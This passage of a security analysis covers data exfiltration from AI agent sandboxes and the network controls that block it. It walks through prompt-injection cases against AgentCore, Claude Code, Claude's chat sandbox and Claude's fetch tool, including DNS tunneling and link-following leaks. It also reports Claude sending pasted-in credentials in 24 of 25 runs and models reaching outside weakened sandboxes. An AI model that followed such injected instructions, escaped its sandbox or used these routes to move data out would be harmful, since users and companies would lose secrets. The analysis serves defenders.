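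An attacker still had to get code running in the sandbox. BeyondTrust did this with a spreadsheet file containing malicious instructions. An agent's model read the file, treated the instructions as part of its task, and wrote a program that followed them. This works only if the agent's developer lets the contents of a file influence the code, which is normal for an agent that analyses data. BeyondTrust also notes that the interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party packages. A package that an attacker had tampered with could open the same channel as soon as a program loaded it, without any malicious instructions to the model.

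### Why AWS left DNS on

AWS took seven and a half months to close the route for good.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the leak |
| 22 October 2025 | AWS reproduces the remote shell |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has rolled back the fix; Unit 42 reports the same leak |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change its documentation instead |
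| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 7 April 2026 | Unit 42 publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS blocks DNS tunneling in sandbox mode |

In a public statement to BeyondTrust, AWS said its services were "operating as expected" and that it had enabled DNS so S3 would work. Access to S3 from sandbox mode had been a key customer requirement. Programs normally reach S3 through a hostname, so removing DNS from the sandbox entirely would have broken that access.

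This explains why the sandbox had to look up S3's names, but not why it looked up any others. The April fix, which Sonrai Security tested, blocked lookups of outside names but still allowed S3's, so AWS could close this route and keep the feature its customers needed.

A narrower rule may have been harder to introduce than it looks. AWS had a fix in production for about two weeks in November, possibly a rule of this kind. It told BeyondTrust only that it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one. Perhaps the fix had broken customers' programs, but AWS didn't say so. Five weeks later, it had given up on a technical fix.

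AWS also rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10, which seems inconsistent with calling it expected behaviour. It gave the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

Gebala believes that AWS had already tightened sandbox mode by the time Unit 42 published, as part of the private disclosure process. BeyondTrust's timeline dates the change eight days later. Gebala ran the test on 26 April, after both dates, so the result can't show which account is right. If BeyondTrust is right, AWS kept to its decision for nearly three months in private and reversed it within a month of publication. Publicity probably contributed to the reversal, though AWS may already have been working on the change.

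### How cloud permissions raised the stakes

An AgentCore interpreter can have access to far more than a spreadsheet a user uploaded to ChatGPT, because its execution role may let it read a company's stored files, databases and passwords.

In BeyondTrust's demonstration, the attacker listed the company's storage buckets through the DNS shell and then read a customer list, a file of API keys and a revenue table. These were sample files of 153 to 228 bytes, so at 45 bytes per lookup, each would take four to six lookups to send. A real customer database could take days, but a real file of API keys might not be much larger than the sample.

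Developers could easily give the interpreter too much access. AWS offers a starter toolkit that sets up an agent with a few commands. The toolkit's default role could read every S3 bucket in the account, use every table in DynamoDB (Amazon's database service) and retrieve every secret in the company's password store. According to BeyondTrust, some open-source examples of code interpreters used the same role. Developers could also reuse a role from another part of AgentCore, since different parts accept the same kind of role. For example, a component that connects an agent to other services might need to retrieve passwords, but the interpreter doesn't need to.

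Users' trust in the sandbox's isolation may have made this worse. Unit 42 writes that because of this trust, users often attach powerful roles to a sandboxed interpreter that they would never give to one with internet access. It gives no figures for how often this happens, but the reasoning makes sense, because what the code can read is less of a worry if nothing can leave the sandbox.

A companion article by Unit 42 describes what an attacker could do with the toolkit's default role for the agent itself. The role's permissions covered every AgentCore agent in the account, not just the one it was created for. An attacker who took over one agent could download the other agents' software images, find the identifiers of their memory stores there, and use them to read or alter past conversations. The attacker could also run code in any interpreter in the account. Because interpreters have their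 own roles, an agent with little access could gain more by using an interpreter whose role had broader permissions.

AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. The warning helps developers who read it, but if someone set up an agent for a trial and kept using it, the agent would presumably still have the old role.

DNS is slow, but it is well suited to stealing the role's temporary credentials, which would fit in a few dozen lookups. Code in the interpreter can request them from a service inside the virtual machine, and Unit 42 lists them among the things an attacker could send out. The attacker could then try them from another computer, where the sandbox's network restrictions don't apply. Code in sandbox mode can connect only to S3, for example, but stolen credentials might also open the company's password store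 until they expire. The attacker could also download large files over an ordinary connection instead of sending them out through DNS.

### Claude Code and Claude's sandbox

Anthropic dealt with a DNS leak in Claude Code before either of the other vendors' cases became public. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Johann Rehberger found it in May 2025, when the agent's main protection was asking the developer to approve commands. Anthropic let some commands it considered safe run without approval, including ping, which checks whether another computer responds, and three tools for looking up domain names.

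All four can trigger a DNS lookup for any name they are given. Rehberger put instructions in a source code file, and Claude Code followed them. It read an API key from the developer's project and put the key in the hostname of a ping command. Claude Code ran the command without asking for approval, and the DNS lookup sent the key to Rehberger's server.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June in version 1.0.4. The advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". The flaw's catalogue number is CVE-2025-55284, and its severity score is 7.1 out of 10.

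The same kind of leak later appeared in the sandbox where Claude runs code for chat users. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* reports that Anthropic's egress proxy correctly refused web requests to unapproved sites, but only after the DNS lookup had gone out. In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarize a Google Drive document that looked like a company policy on using AI. Claude followed instructions in the document to save an earlier message from the chat and try to contact an outside site. The proxy returned error 403, but Zenity's server still received the message.

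As a result, Claude's domain allowlist didn't limit where a small amount of data could go. The Files API attack needed an approved host that would accept an upload, but the DNS attack could use any domain the attacker owned. Zenity used the default settings and doesn't say whether switching off network access would have stopped the lookups.

Zenity reported the leak on 28 November 2025 and confirmed on 12 December that Anthropic had closed it. When Zenity's researcher repeated the test a few months later, it worked again because a newer deployment had brought the problem back. Anthropic seems to have undone its fix by accident, unlike AWS, which had withdrawn its fix deliberately.

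The researcher then built a remote shell using a Python data file in a format that can run code when a program opens it. When Claude opened the file to see what was in it, the code started and kept the sandbox busy for as long as the session lasted, so Claude couldn't finish its reply. A user would probably have assumed Claude was taking a long time to read the file.

Anthropic closed Zenity Labs' second report as a duplicate on 29 May 2026, the day it arrived. Another researcher had already told the company that DNS lookups were getting out again, and Anthropic reasoned that blocking them would also stop the replies the shell depended on. Zenity doesn't say whether or when Anthropic blocked the lookups again.

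## Can the model or the user be relied on to stop the leak?

Neither the model nor the user is reliable enough to be the only defence. While the routes described so far were open, vendors relied partly on the model to refuse hidden instructions and partly on the user to watch what the model did. In one large test, the best current models resisted more than 99% of single attempts. But an attacker can often try again, and a model has much less reason to refuse when the user pastes in the attacker's instructions. Users approve nearly every request they see, and many couldn't tell a malicious command from a normal one.

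### How often hidden instructions work on current models

The most detailed figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. It worked with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers to build a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that people had submitted to its public competitions and that worked well across different models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen, and are designed to make the agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the results.

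Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its failures. The company trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer models, with 200 attempts at each scenario.

OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in its own tests, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, scored 95.80%, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (鲍).

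| Model | Attack | Attempts | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.4% / 3.6% / 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, coding tasks | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning on | Shade, coding tasks | 200 per scenario | 2.68% of attempts; 27 of 40 scenarios |
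| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Single overall score | About 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Single overall score | About 4.2% |

The OpenAI scores can't be ranked against the others because the attacks were different. Within Gray Swan's benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the models from other developers. Attacks on most of those models succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time after 15 attempts. Outside tests matter most for Google's models because VentureBeat found in mid-2026 that Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x, while OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks.

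The table describes models slightly older than the latest versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

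How often attacks succeed against a model also depends on which attacks the testers use. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model, using nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The new attacks were probably harder to resist, but the test conditions had also changed. Shade, a tool that adapts its attacks, succeeded far more often than either figure.

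### How a small rate grows over repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can change the document and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, for example, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 9.5%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
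|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Fable 5.1, benchmark) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.4% (Opus 5, benchmark) | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, if its score is a rate per attempt) | 25% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 9.26% (Fable 5.1, Shade) | 62% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Fable 5.1's 0.1% in the top row is a rough estimate, based on only five successes in 7,124 runs. The true rate could plausibly be half or double that.

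The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the chance of the next. Gray Swan's results show that this is only partly true. At 9.26% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly break every coding scenario, yet nine of the 40 held. Some tasks are evidently much easier to attack than others, and successes are concentrated in those tasks. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern when operating a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, a single attack worked 17.8% of the time and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have passed 98% after only 20. The table therefore probably overstates the risk from a long series of attempts on one task, but repeated attempts still make a successful attack more likely.

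Anthropic argues that real attackers have a harder time than Shade because they don't know the target's exact set-up and because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. This is a good argument when an attacker keeps sending documents to the same company, but a weaker one when the attacker, like Rehberger, makes the failed attempts in private.

An attacker can also target many people once each. Anthropic gives the example of a single email, sent to a thousand inboxes, with hidden text for any agent that summarizes the inbox. At a 0.1% success rate, the attacker could expect about one success. The attempts wouldn't be independent, because every agent would read the same text, so most such emails would probably fail against everyone and an occasional one would succeed against many people.

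### When the user pastes in the attack

In a planned internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague an email that looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions, but among the set-up steps it asked Claude to read the file that holds the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. Anthropic reports that Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt, but doesn't say which model it used.

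Training against injection doesn't address this case. It teaches a model to recognize instructions that come from somewhere other than the user, such as a web page or a tool's output, and to keep to the user's request. Here, the upload request Claude received appeared to come from the user. Anthropic's classifiers (smaller models that look for suspicious content or actions) also compare activity with the user's intent, so they had no mismatch to detect. A model could reject every hidden instruction in Gray Swan's benchmark and still run a script that its user had copied from an email. Check Point's pasted prompt worked the same way on ChatGPT, which treated it as the user's own request.

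Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have done the same with that script. This may be too generous, since a careful contractor might ask why cloud keys had to go to an unfamiliar address. Anthropic could train Claude to ask too. But developers often have good reasons to send credentials to a server, such as setting up a new service, and Claude usually can't tell who owns the server. Stricter refusals would interrupt some of that work.

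It isn't clear that newer models do better. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic also compared how often models refuse malicious requests without the additional safeguards in its products, and Opus 5.5 refused least often. Neither finding covers disguised requests like the one in the email, so the 24 out of 25 result remains the most direct evidence.

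The same text can also become an indirect injection. When the team posted the prompt in Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

A model may also cross a boundary with no attacker involved. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, when something outside the sandbox would help them finish a routine task.

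### What a watching user can notice

Claude Code originally asked the developer for permission before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. The approval rate for malicious requests would be a better measure, but Anthropic doesn't give one. It does report that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks.

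Experienced users approved requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. They seem to watch the overall direction of a task instead of checking each step. This can work when an agent drifts off course over several minutes, but it helps much less against an upload that takes a second or two, because stopping Claude afterwards doesn't undo the upload.

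Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can at least read a shell command. But Anthropic advised everyone who used the chat sandbox to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. When Cowork came out in January 2026 with a warning to look for suspicious actions, Willison objected that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to recognize the signs of a prompt injection.

The published attacks mostly support Willison. Anthropic's advice offered some protection against Rehberger's attack, because a user who had asked for a summary of one document might have wondered why Claude was searching old chats. The Cowork theft was harder to spot because the user had asked Claude to read the folder, and even an expert might see a DNS leak only as a failed connection. Asking the assistant is no more reliable, as ChatGPT's false denial showed.

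Anthropic's later view that office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands is close to Willison's. The company also expects supervision to get harder for developers as models write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

### What these defences still add

Rehberger found that refusals make attacks harder, and an attacker who gets only one chance at a particular target can't count on that attempt succeeding. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. It also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

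Checks around the model help as well. Anthropic's probes inspect the text that a tool returns and flag apparent injected instructions before the model acts on them. With the probes on, Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% to 2.05% of attempts, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios.

A model or a user can also catch misuse that no network rule covers. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox, and a hidden instruction in one email tells it to forward the last month's messages to a stranger. The agent sends them through an approved mail service with the user's own credential, using a connector the user approved, so a filter that checks only the destination and the credential would let them through. To stop the theft, someone or something has to notice that a summary doesn't require forwarding mail.

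Anthropic now gives part of this job to a classifier. In auto mode, the default in Claude Code, the classifier checks actions before they run and blocks those that seem dangerous, so users are interrupted far less often than with manual approval. According to Anthropic, it stops about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude goes further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands. It misses the other 17% even though the model is trying to help, and an attacker who designs a command to look routine may well get past it more often.

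## Which network controls close these routes, and what do they leave open?

A proxy that checks the API key in each request can stop the Files API upload, and a DNS filter can stop the DNS leak, but neither stops both. Other measures, such as read-only package mirrors and narrow cloud permissions, close smaller routes or reduce what a thief can take. All of these controls depend on a filter that enforces its settings, and several filters have failed to do so.

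### Tying each request to one session

Credential binding allows a request to an approved service only if it carries the credential issued to that sandbox session. Anthropic added it to Claude Cowork after the Files API leak. In the design that Anthropic described in May 2026, a request from Cowork's virtual machine to api.anthropic.com goes through these steps:

1. **Token.** The virtual machine holds a token for its own session, with fewer rights than the user's login. The login stays in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine.
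2. **Interception.** A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts the request and decrypts it.
3. **Comparison.** The proxy checks whether the request carries the session's token, and rejects any other key.
4. **Headers.** The proxy blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from the web.
5. **Forwarding.** The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to the API.

The proxy rejects any key other than the session's own token, so it can block an attacker's key without finding out who owns it.

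Blocking the headers prevents a leak that the comparison would miss. Some API features make Anthropic's servers retrieve a web page for the caller. A program could use such a feature with the session's valid token and put stolen text in the page's address. The sandbox's allowlist doesn't restrict Anthropic's servers, so they would send out the text when they requested the page. Anthropic doesn't name the headers it blocks.

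On Embrace The Red, Rehberger proposed limiting Claude to the logged-in user's account. That would have stopped the same upload, but it is a looser rule and probably harder to build. An account can have many keys, so the proxy would need a way to look up which ones belong to the user. Comparing a request with a single token is much simpler. Anthropic can also revoke a session's token without affecting the user's login.

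Under either rule, code can still write to the user's own account. This is harmless unless outsiders can read what it writes there. Anthropic has blocked one way this could happen in its chat product. It says people on the Free, Pro and Max plans can't publicly share a conversation that contains files from the code sandbox.

Cowork's proxy protects only one service. Every other multi-tenant service on the list would need its own check, such as one for uploads to GitHub with an attacker's GitHub credential. Only two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside its kernel, where they would survive an attacker with root access. The proxy runs inside the machine, so it is presumably not one of them, and the SharedRoot researchers did gain root access there.

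### Listing the accounts a network may use

Many companies already enforce tenant restrictions at the edge of their own networks. A tenant is one customer's area within a shared service, and a tenant restriction stops people on a company's network from using any tenant except the company's own. Companies mainly use these restrictions to keep employees from working in personal accounts.

Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes tenant restrictions for Enterprise plans and for organizations that use Anthropic's developer console. The customer's proxy decrypts each request to Claude and adds a header that lists the approved organizations. Anthropic checks whether the request's login or API key belongs to one of them, and returns a 403 error if it doesn't.

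The tenant-restriction header would stop an upload with an attacker's key if the upload passed through the company's proxy. In Rehberger's attack, the upload did not pass through the proxy because the code ran on Anthropic's servers and connected to the API from there. The header is more useful for a sandbox on an employee's computer, such as Claude Code's, but only while that computer sends its traffic through the company's network. A request without the header is not restricted, as Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions* explains for the government version of Claude.

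The proxy must also replace any copy of the header that a program has added. If the proxy only appends its own list, the request can arrive with two copies of the header. Depending on how the proxy merges them, the request either fails or gets past the restriction. Ordinary traffic still works in both cases, so an administrator may not notice the mistake. Anthropic suggests testing this by having a program send a header that names the agency's real tenant while the proxy's list names a different one. The request should fail with error 403.

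Tenant headers could also help with a problem in Anthropic's own products. The API can identify a key's owner but not whose sandbox sent the request. In principle, the egress proxy for claude.ai could add a header naming the user's organization, and the API could then refuse keys belonging to any other organization. Anthropic hasn't said that it does this.

Other services' headers may not cover the same attack. OpenAI's *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a header that limits which ChatGPT workspaces people can log in to. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's network documentation, lists that header only for chatgpt.com and its subdomains, whereas its entry for Claude includes the Claude API's hostname. An upload to OpenAI's API with an attacker's key involves no ChatGPT login, so the ChatGPT header probably wouldn't block it.

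Trend Micro's *Adding tenancy restriction* says that a company can use Microsoft's header to make services such as Copilot accept only accounts from the company's domain. Cato Networks' *Managing Tenant Restrictions for SaaS Apps (Tenant Restrictions Policy)* tells administrators to attach the rule to Microsoft's login service, which suggests that the check happens at sign-in. Google's YouTube header, which *Configure Custom Headers* also lists, sets how strictly YouTube filters content but doesn't restrict accounts.

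### Keeping storage requests inside the company

Rules for cloud storage need to specify which buckets are allowed, since the bucket determines who receives the data. On AWS, a customer can connect a private network to S3 through a VPC endpoint, whose policy can allow requests only to buckets in the customer's own accounts. The endpoint then blocks requests to an attacker's bucket, even though that bucket is also on S3.

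This works for AgentCore's VPC mode because the customer controls the network. Gebala found that code in a test network without an S3 endpoint couldn't connect to S3. The customer can leave the endpoint out, or add one with a restrictive policy if the agent needs files.

In sandbox mode, AWS runs the network and the customer has no endpoint to attach a policy to. Gebala recommends limiting the execution role's S3 permissions instead. That helps when the code uses the role to reach a bucket, but Sonrai Security found that code could write to another organization's public bucket with no role at all. An attacker can therefore get around the role's limits by making the receiving bucket public. Sandbox mode is a poor choice for data that must not leave the company, even with a well-designed role.

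### What a proxy can enforce after decrypting traffic

A proxy that inspects TLS traffic can limit what code does at an approved host. It might allow GET requests that read from a service but refuse the POST request that uploads a file. A list of permitted functions is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If a proxy blocked only Anthropic's file-upload function, code could still send messages to the attacker's account, as Rehberger first thought of doing.

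Path rules work best when the path identifies the recipient. In *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, the blogger derivai describes such a rule in Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for the workplace chat service Slack. Git commands that use a github.com address go to a separate relay, which serves only repositories attached to the session. When derivai tried to copy the Linux kernel's public repository, the relay refused with error 403. It should also refuse requests to an attacker's repository, even though the sandbox can use GitHub.

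Inspection should also defeat two of the tricks for getting past hostname filters. A proxy that decrypts the request can detect domain fronting by comparing the hostname in the request with the one in the TLS handshake. AIR's attack on Vercel Sandbox relied on the sandbox sending a specially designed certificate to an approved server. An inspecting proxy completes the handshake itself and opens its own connection to the server, so the certificate wouldn't reach the server. Nobody has published a test of AIR's attack against such a proxy, but derivai reports that Claude Tag's proxy doesn't support certificates from client programs.

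A proxy that can read a request may still have no useful rule for it. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* examined Anthropic's hosted service for developers' agents in April 2026. The researchers allowed only one host, api.github.com, but the session's access token for the proxy listed six more that Anthropic had added for its own operations, including api.anthropic.com. The proxy decrypted all the traffic, so it could have compared API keys. Pluto Security doesn't report trying an upload with another customer's key, so it is unknown whether the Files API attack would have worked there.

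Any program in the sandbox could also read the full list of approved hosts from the access token, so an attacker who got code running there could learn where data might be sent. However, when the researchers tried the token in another container, the proxy refused the request, probably because it also checked which container the connection came from.

A proxy also needs a firm rule for hosts that its settings don't cover. In an early test of Claude Tag, derivai opened a connection to a private server on port 443, and the server received the start of a TLS handshake from one of Anthropic's addresses. In the same article, derivai later describes a strict allowlist that rejects unlisted hosts, but also reports logged connections that the proxy let through because it had no rule for them. Anthropic closed derivai's report as expected behaviour. It is unclear from this evidence whether code could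 send data to any server, and refusing unknown hosts by default would remove the doubt.

Some leaks look like normal traffic even after a proxy decrypts them. For example, a program can submit data to an attacker's Google Form in an ordinary GET request. Searching requests for passwords or customer names doesn't reliably catch leaks, because a program can encrypt a file before sending it. A proxy can identify who will receive a request much more reliably than what the request contains.

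### Read-only package mirrors

A read-only package mirror stops code from publishing private data as a new package, as long as the public registry isn't on the allowlist. ChatGPT's installers logged in to OpenAI's mirror as "reader", which suggests they could only download packages, although Willison didn't report trying to upload.

A package mirror does not restrict connections to other approved hosts. A sandbox with a perfect mirror and an open connection to api.anthropic.com would still have been vulnerable to Rehberger's attack.

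A mirror that copies the whole public registry can also deliver malicious packages. derivai points out that installation scripts in Claude Tag's virtual machine run as root, so an injected instruction to install a particular package could give an attacker control of the machine. Companies can reduce that risk by limiting the mirror to packages they have reviewed, or by installing all required packages in advance and closing the package route.

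### Download tools that accept only known addresses

Claude and ChatGPT can also fetch web pages and files through tools that run outside the sandbox. These tools open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so that the model can't leak a user's secret by adding it to an address.

An early 2026 version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says Claude could fetch an address only if it came from a user's message, a search result, a page Claude had already fetched, or the output of a tool on the developer's side. Claude couldn't fetch an address that it had made up or that code in its sandbox had produced. The sandbox restriction matters because a short program could easily combine a secret with an attacker's address.

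In *The Memory Heist*, Ayush Paul (2026) describes a way around the rule in Claude's chat product. Paul first asked Claude to open an address on a test site with Paul's name added to it, and the tool refused. But Claude could follow links on pages it had already fetched, and a site's owner chooses those links. Paul built pages that each offered a link for every letter. Claude spelled out the name by following the links one at a time, so the server could record it even though Claude never constructed an address.

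If each page offers k links and the model follows n links in turn, the server can distinguish kⁿ different messages. Paul's pages each had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen. Claude needed ten fetches to spell "ayush-paul", enough to distinguish about 200 trillion messages.

Claude still had to agree to do this. Paul's first few cover stories made it suspicious, but one eventually worked, and Claude gave up Paul's name, employer and home town from its memory. The site showed the malicious page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, according to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. Someone who checked the address in an ordinary browser would not have seen it.

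Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It then stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. This closes Paul's route, because the attacker can no longer supply the links the tool chooses between. The tool can still choose between addresses in search results. To exploit that, an attacker would need to get many pages into a search engine and have them appear together, which is much harder than putting links on a website. Still, no rule based on known addresses stops the leak completely.

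Anthropic had warned of a "residual risk" before Paul's report and suggested two limits for developers: a cap on the number of fetches and a list of permitted domains. A cap gives limited protection, because three fetches from a page with 1,000 links can convey any nine-digit number. A list of permitted domains would have stopped Paul's attack, because the test site wouldn't have been on it.

Paul tested only Claude, but ChatGPT's download tool depends on a similar rule. The finding is a reason to check how an address can enter a ChatGPT conversation, as well as whether the model can make one up.

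### Restricting domain-name lookups

The simplest protection against DNS tunneling is to give the sandbox no resolver. A program then sends the hostname to the egress proxy, which checks its allowlist and looks up the address only if the host is on it. The check must come first. Zenity Labs got data out of Claude's chat sandbox because the hostname was looked up before the request was refused.

Pluto Security found this arrangement in Claude Managed Agents when the developer had limited network access. The container's list of DNS servers was empty. If a program bypassed the proxy, its DNS lookups failed and its direct connections to IP addresses timed out. These results suggest that the DNS route is closed but don't prove it, because a lookup can fail inside a sandbox after the query has already reached an outside server. Other researchers found leaks by monitoring their own name servers,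 but Pluto Security doesn't report doing this.

If software in the sandbox needs a DNS resolver, the vendor can supply one that answers only for approved names and forwards no other queries. AgentCore's sandbox mode has apparently worked this way since April 2026. An attacker could still receive data if the approved names included a domain whose owner lets customers run name servers for its subdomains. Names under amazonaws.com are safer in this respect because AWS runs the name servers. But allowing connections to *.amazonaws.com would let code reach an attacker's S3 bucket.

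In a customer's own network, a DNS firewall can do the same job by checking queries that pass through the network's resolver against lists of allowed or blocked domains. Only a list of allowed domains reliably stops a one-query leak. A list of known malicious domains won't include a domain the attacker has just registered, and software that looks for tunneling has to analyse some traffic before it can raise an alarm.

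A DNS firewall and a connection filter each block some traffic that the other misses. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* warns that an agent could look up a blocked domain and then connect directly to its IP address, which a hostname filter may not recognize, so it recommends adding a DNS firewall. But a DNS firewall can't stop code that already knows the IP address, or code that queries a different resolver over an open internet connection. Stopping both requires a rule that blocks all direct connections.

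### Does VPC mode isolate the code completely?

AWS told BeyondTrust that AgentCore's VPC mode "provides complete network isolation". It had made a similar claim about sandbox mode, which turned out to be wrong.

Gebala's test contradicts that claim for a network without a DNS firewall, because the code could still look up google.com. A DNS firewall that allowed only names under amazonaws.com stopped this, and the code's private connection to AgentCore still worked.

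Gebala didn't run a name server, so the test doesn't show data arriving at an attacker's machine. The conclusion is still sound, because a resolver that answers for any domain has to query the domain's own server for a name it hasn't seen before. BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had both received such queries from sandbox mode, and there is no obvious reason why a hostname containing a secret would be handled differently when sent from VPC mode.

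The disagreement is mostly about what "provides" means. A customer can get nearly complete isolation in VPC mode, but selecting the mode isn't enough. AWS did say in its statement that the mode requires more configuration, and it listed endpoints, security groups and network ACLs. Security groups and network ACLs filter connections, but neither can block queries to Amazon's built-in resolver. AWS also promised "complete control over DNS resolution", which is accurate for a customer who uses that control. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for an agent, includes a DNS firewall.

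AWS's compliance rule can give a false sense of security because, according to AWS, it checks only the network mode. It fails every custom interpreter in sandbox mode, where Gebala found that outside domain names didn't resolve, but passes interpreters in VPC mode even if they can look up any domain name on the internet. Failing sandbox mode is reasonable because code there can reach S3. However, a company that relies on the rule has to check separately that its VPC has a DNS firewall.

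### Leaving less to steal

Vendors and developers can also limit what the sandbox contains, so a leak does less damage. In Claude Managed Agents, a developer can store credentials for outside services in a vault. When Claude calls a service, a proxy outside the sandbox finds the matching credential and adds it to the request. Pluto Security considers this the platform's strongest protection, because code in the sandbox can't send out a credential it never receives.

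The vault doesn't protect secrets stored elsewhere, such as a password in an environment variable, an attached file or the developer's instructions. The researchers confirmed that the agent could read all three.

Claude Tag uses a similar method. Its environment contains placeholders where a program would expect cloud and GitHub credentials, and a proxy substitutes the real ones after a request leaves the virtual machine. An injected instruction could still misuse the connection during the session, for example by reading a private repository, but the attacker couldn't steal the credential and use it later from another computer.

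In AgentCore, by contrast, code in the interpreter can request the execution role's temporary credentials. Since February 2026, new agents have by default used a version of the credential service that requires a program to get a token first. This makes some indirect attacks harder, but Gebala found that code in sandbox mode could still reach the part of the service that issues tokens. Anyone who controls the code can therefore probably get the role's credentials, so the damage they can do depends mainly on the role's permissions.

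BeyondTrust advises companies to list their interpreters with each one's network mode and permissions. An interpreter that analyses sales figures might need to read one folder in S3, but it doesn't need the company's passwords, which the starter toolkit's default role could retrieve.

Limiting access to files can stop a theft that looks authorized, such as the one in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Anthropic concluded that only environmental controls would have helped, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials folder out of Claude's reach. But people use code interpreters to analyse their own documents, and limiting file access doesn't protect a spreadsheet that the user has asked Claude to read.

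### Two thefts against each control

The table shows how each control, on its own, affects two thefts. In the upload, code sends a file to the Files API using an attacker's key. In the DNS leak, code puts a password in a single domain-name lookup. The sandbox can reach api.anthropic.com and use a resolver that answers for any name, unless the control in that row changes this. The results are inferred from how each control works, because nobody has tested them all in one system.

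| Control | Files API upload | One-query DNS leak |
|---|---|---|
| Domain allowlist, hostname only | Passed | Passed |
| Credential binding, as in Cowork | Stopped | Passed |
| Tenant header, sandbox traffic crosses the company's proxy | Stopped | Passed |
| Tenant header, sandbox on the vendor's servers | Passed | Passed |
| S3 endpoint policy | Passed | Passed |
| TLS inspection with no rule for keys or paths | Passed | Passed |
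| TLS inspection that refuses the file-upload function | Stopped | Passed |
| Read-only package mirror | Passed | Passed |
| Download tool limited to known addresses | Passed | Passed |
| No resolver in the sandbox; proxy checks names first | Passed | Stopped |
| Resolver or DNS firewall that allows only approved names | Passed | Stopped |
| DNS firewall that blocks known malicious domains | Passed | Passed |
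| Secrets and broad cloud roles kept outside | Passed, with less to take | Passed if the code can read the password elsewhere |
| No egress at all, including DNS | Stopped | Stopped |

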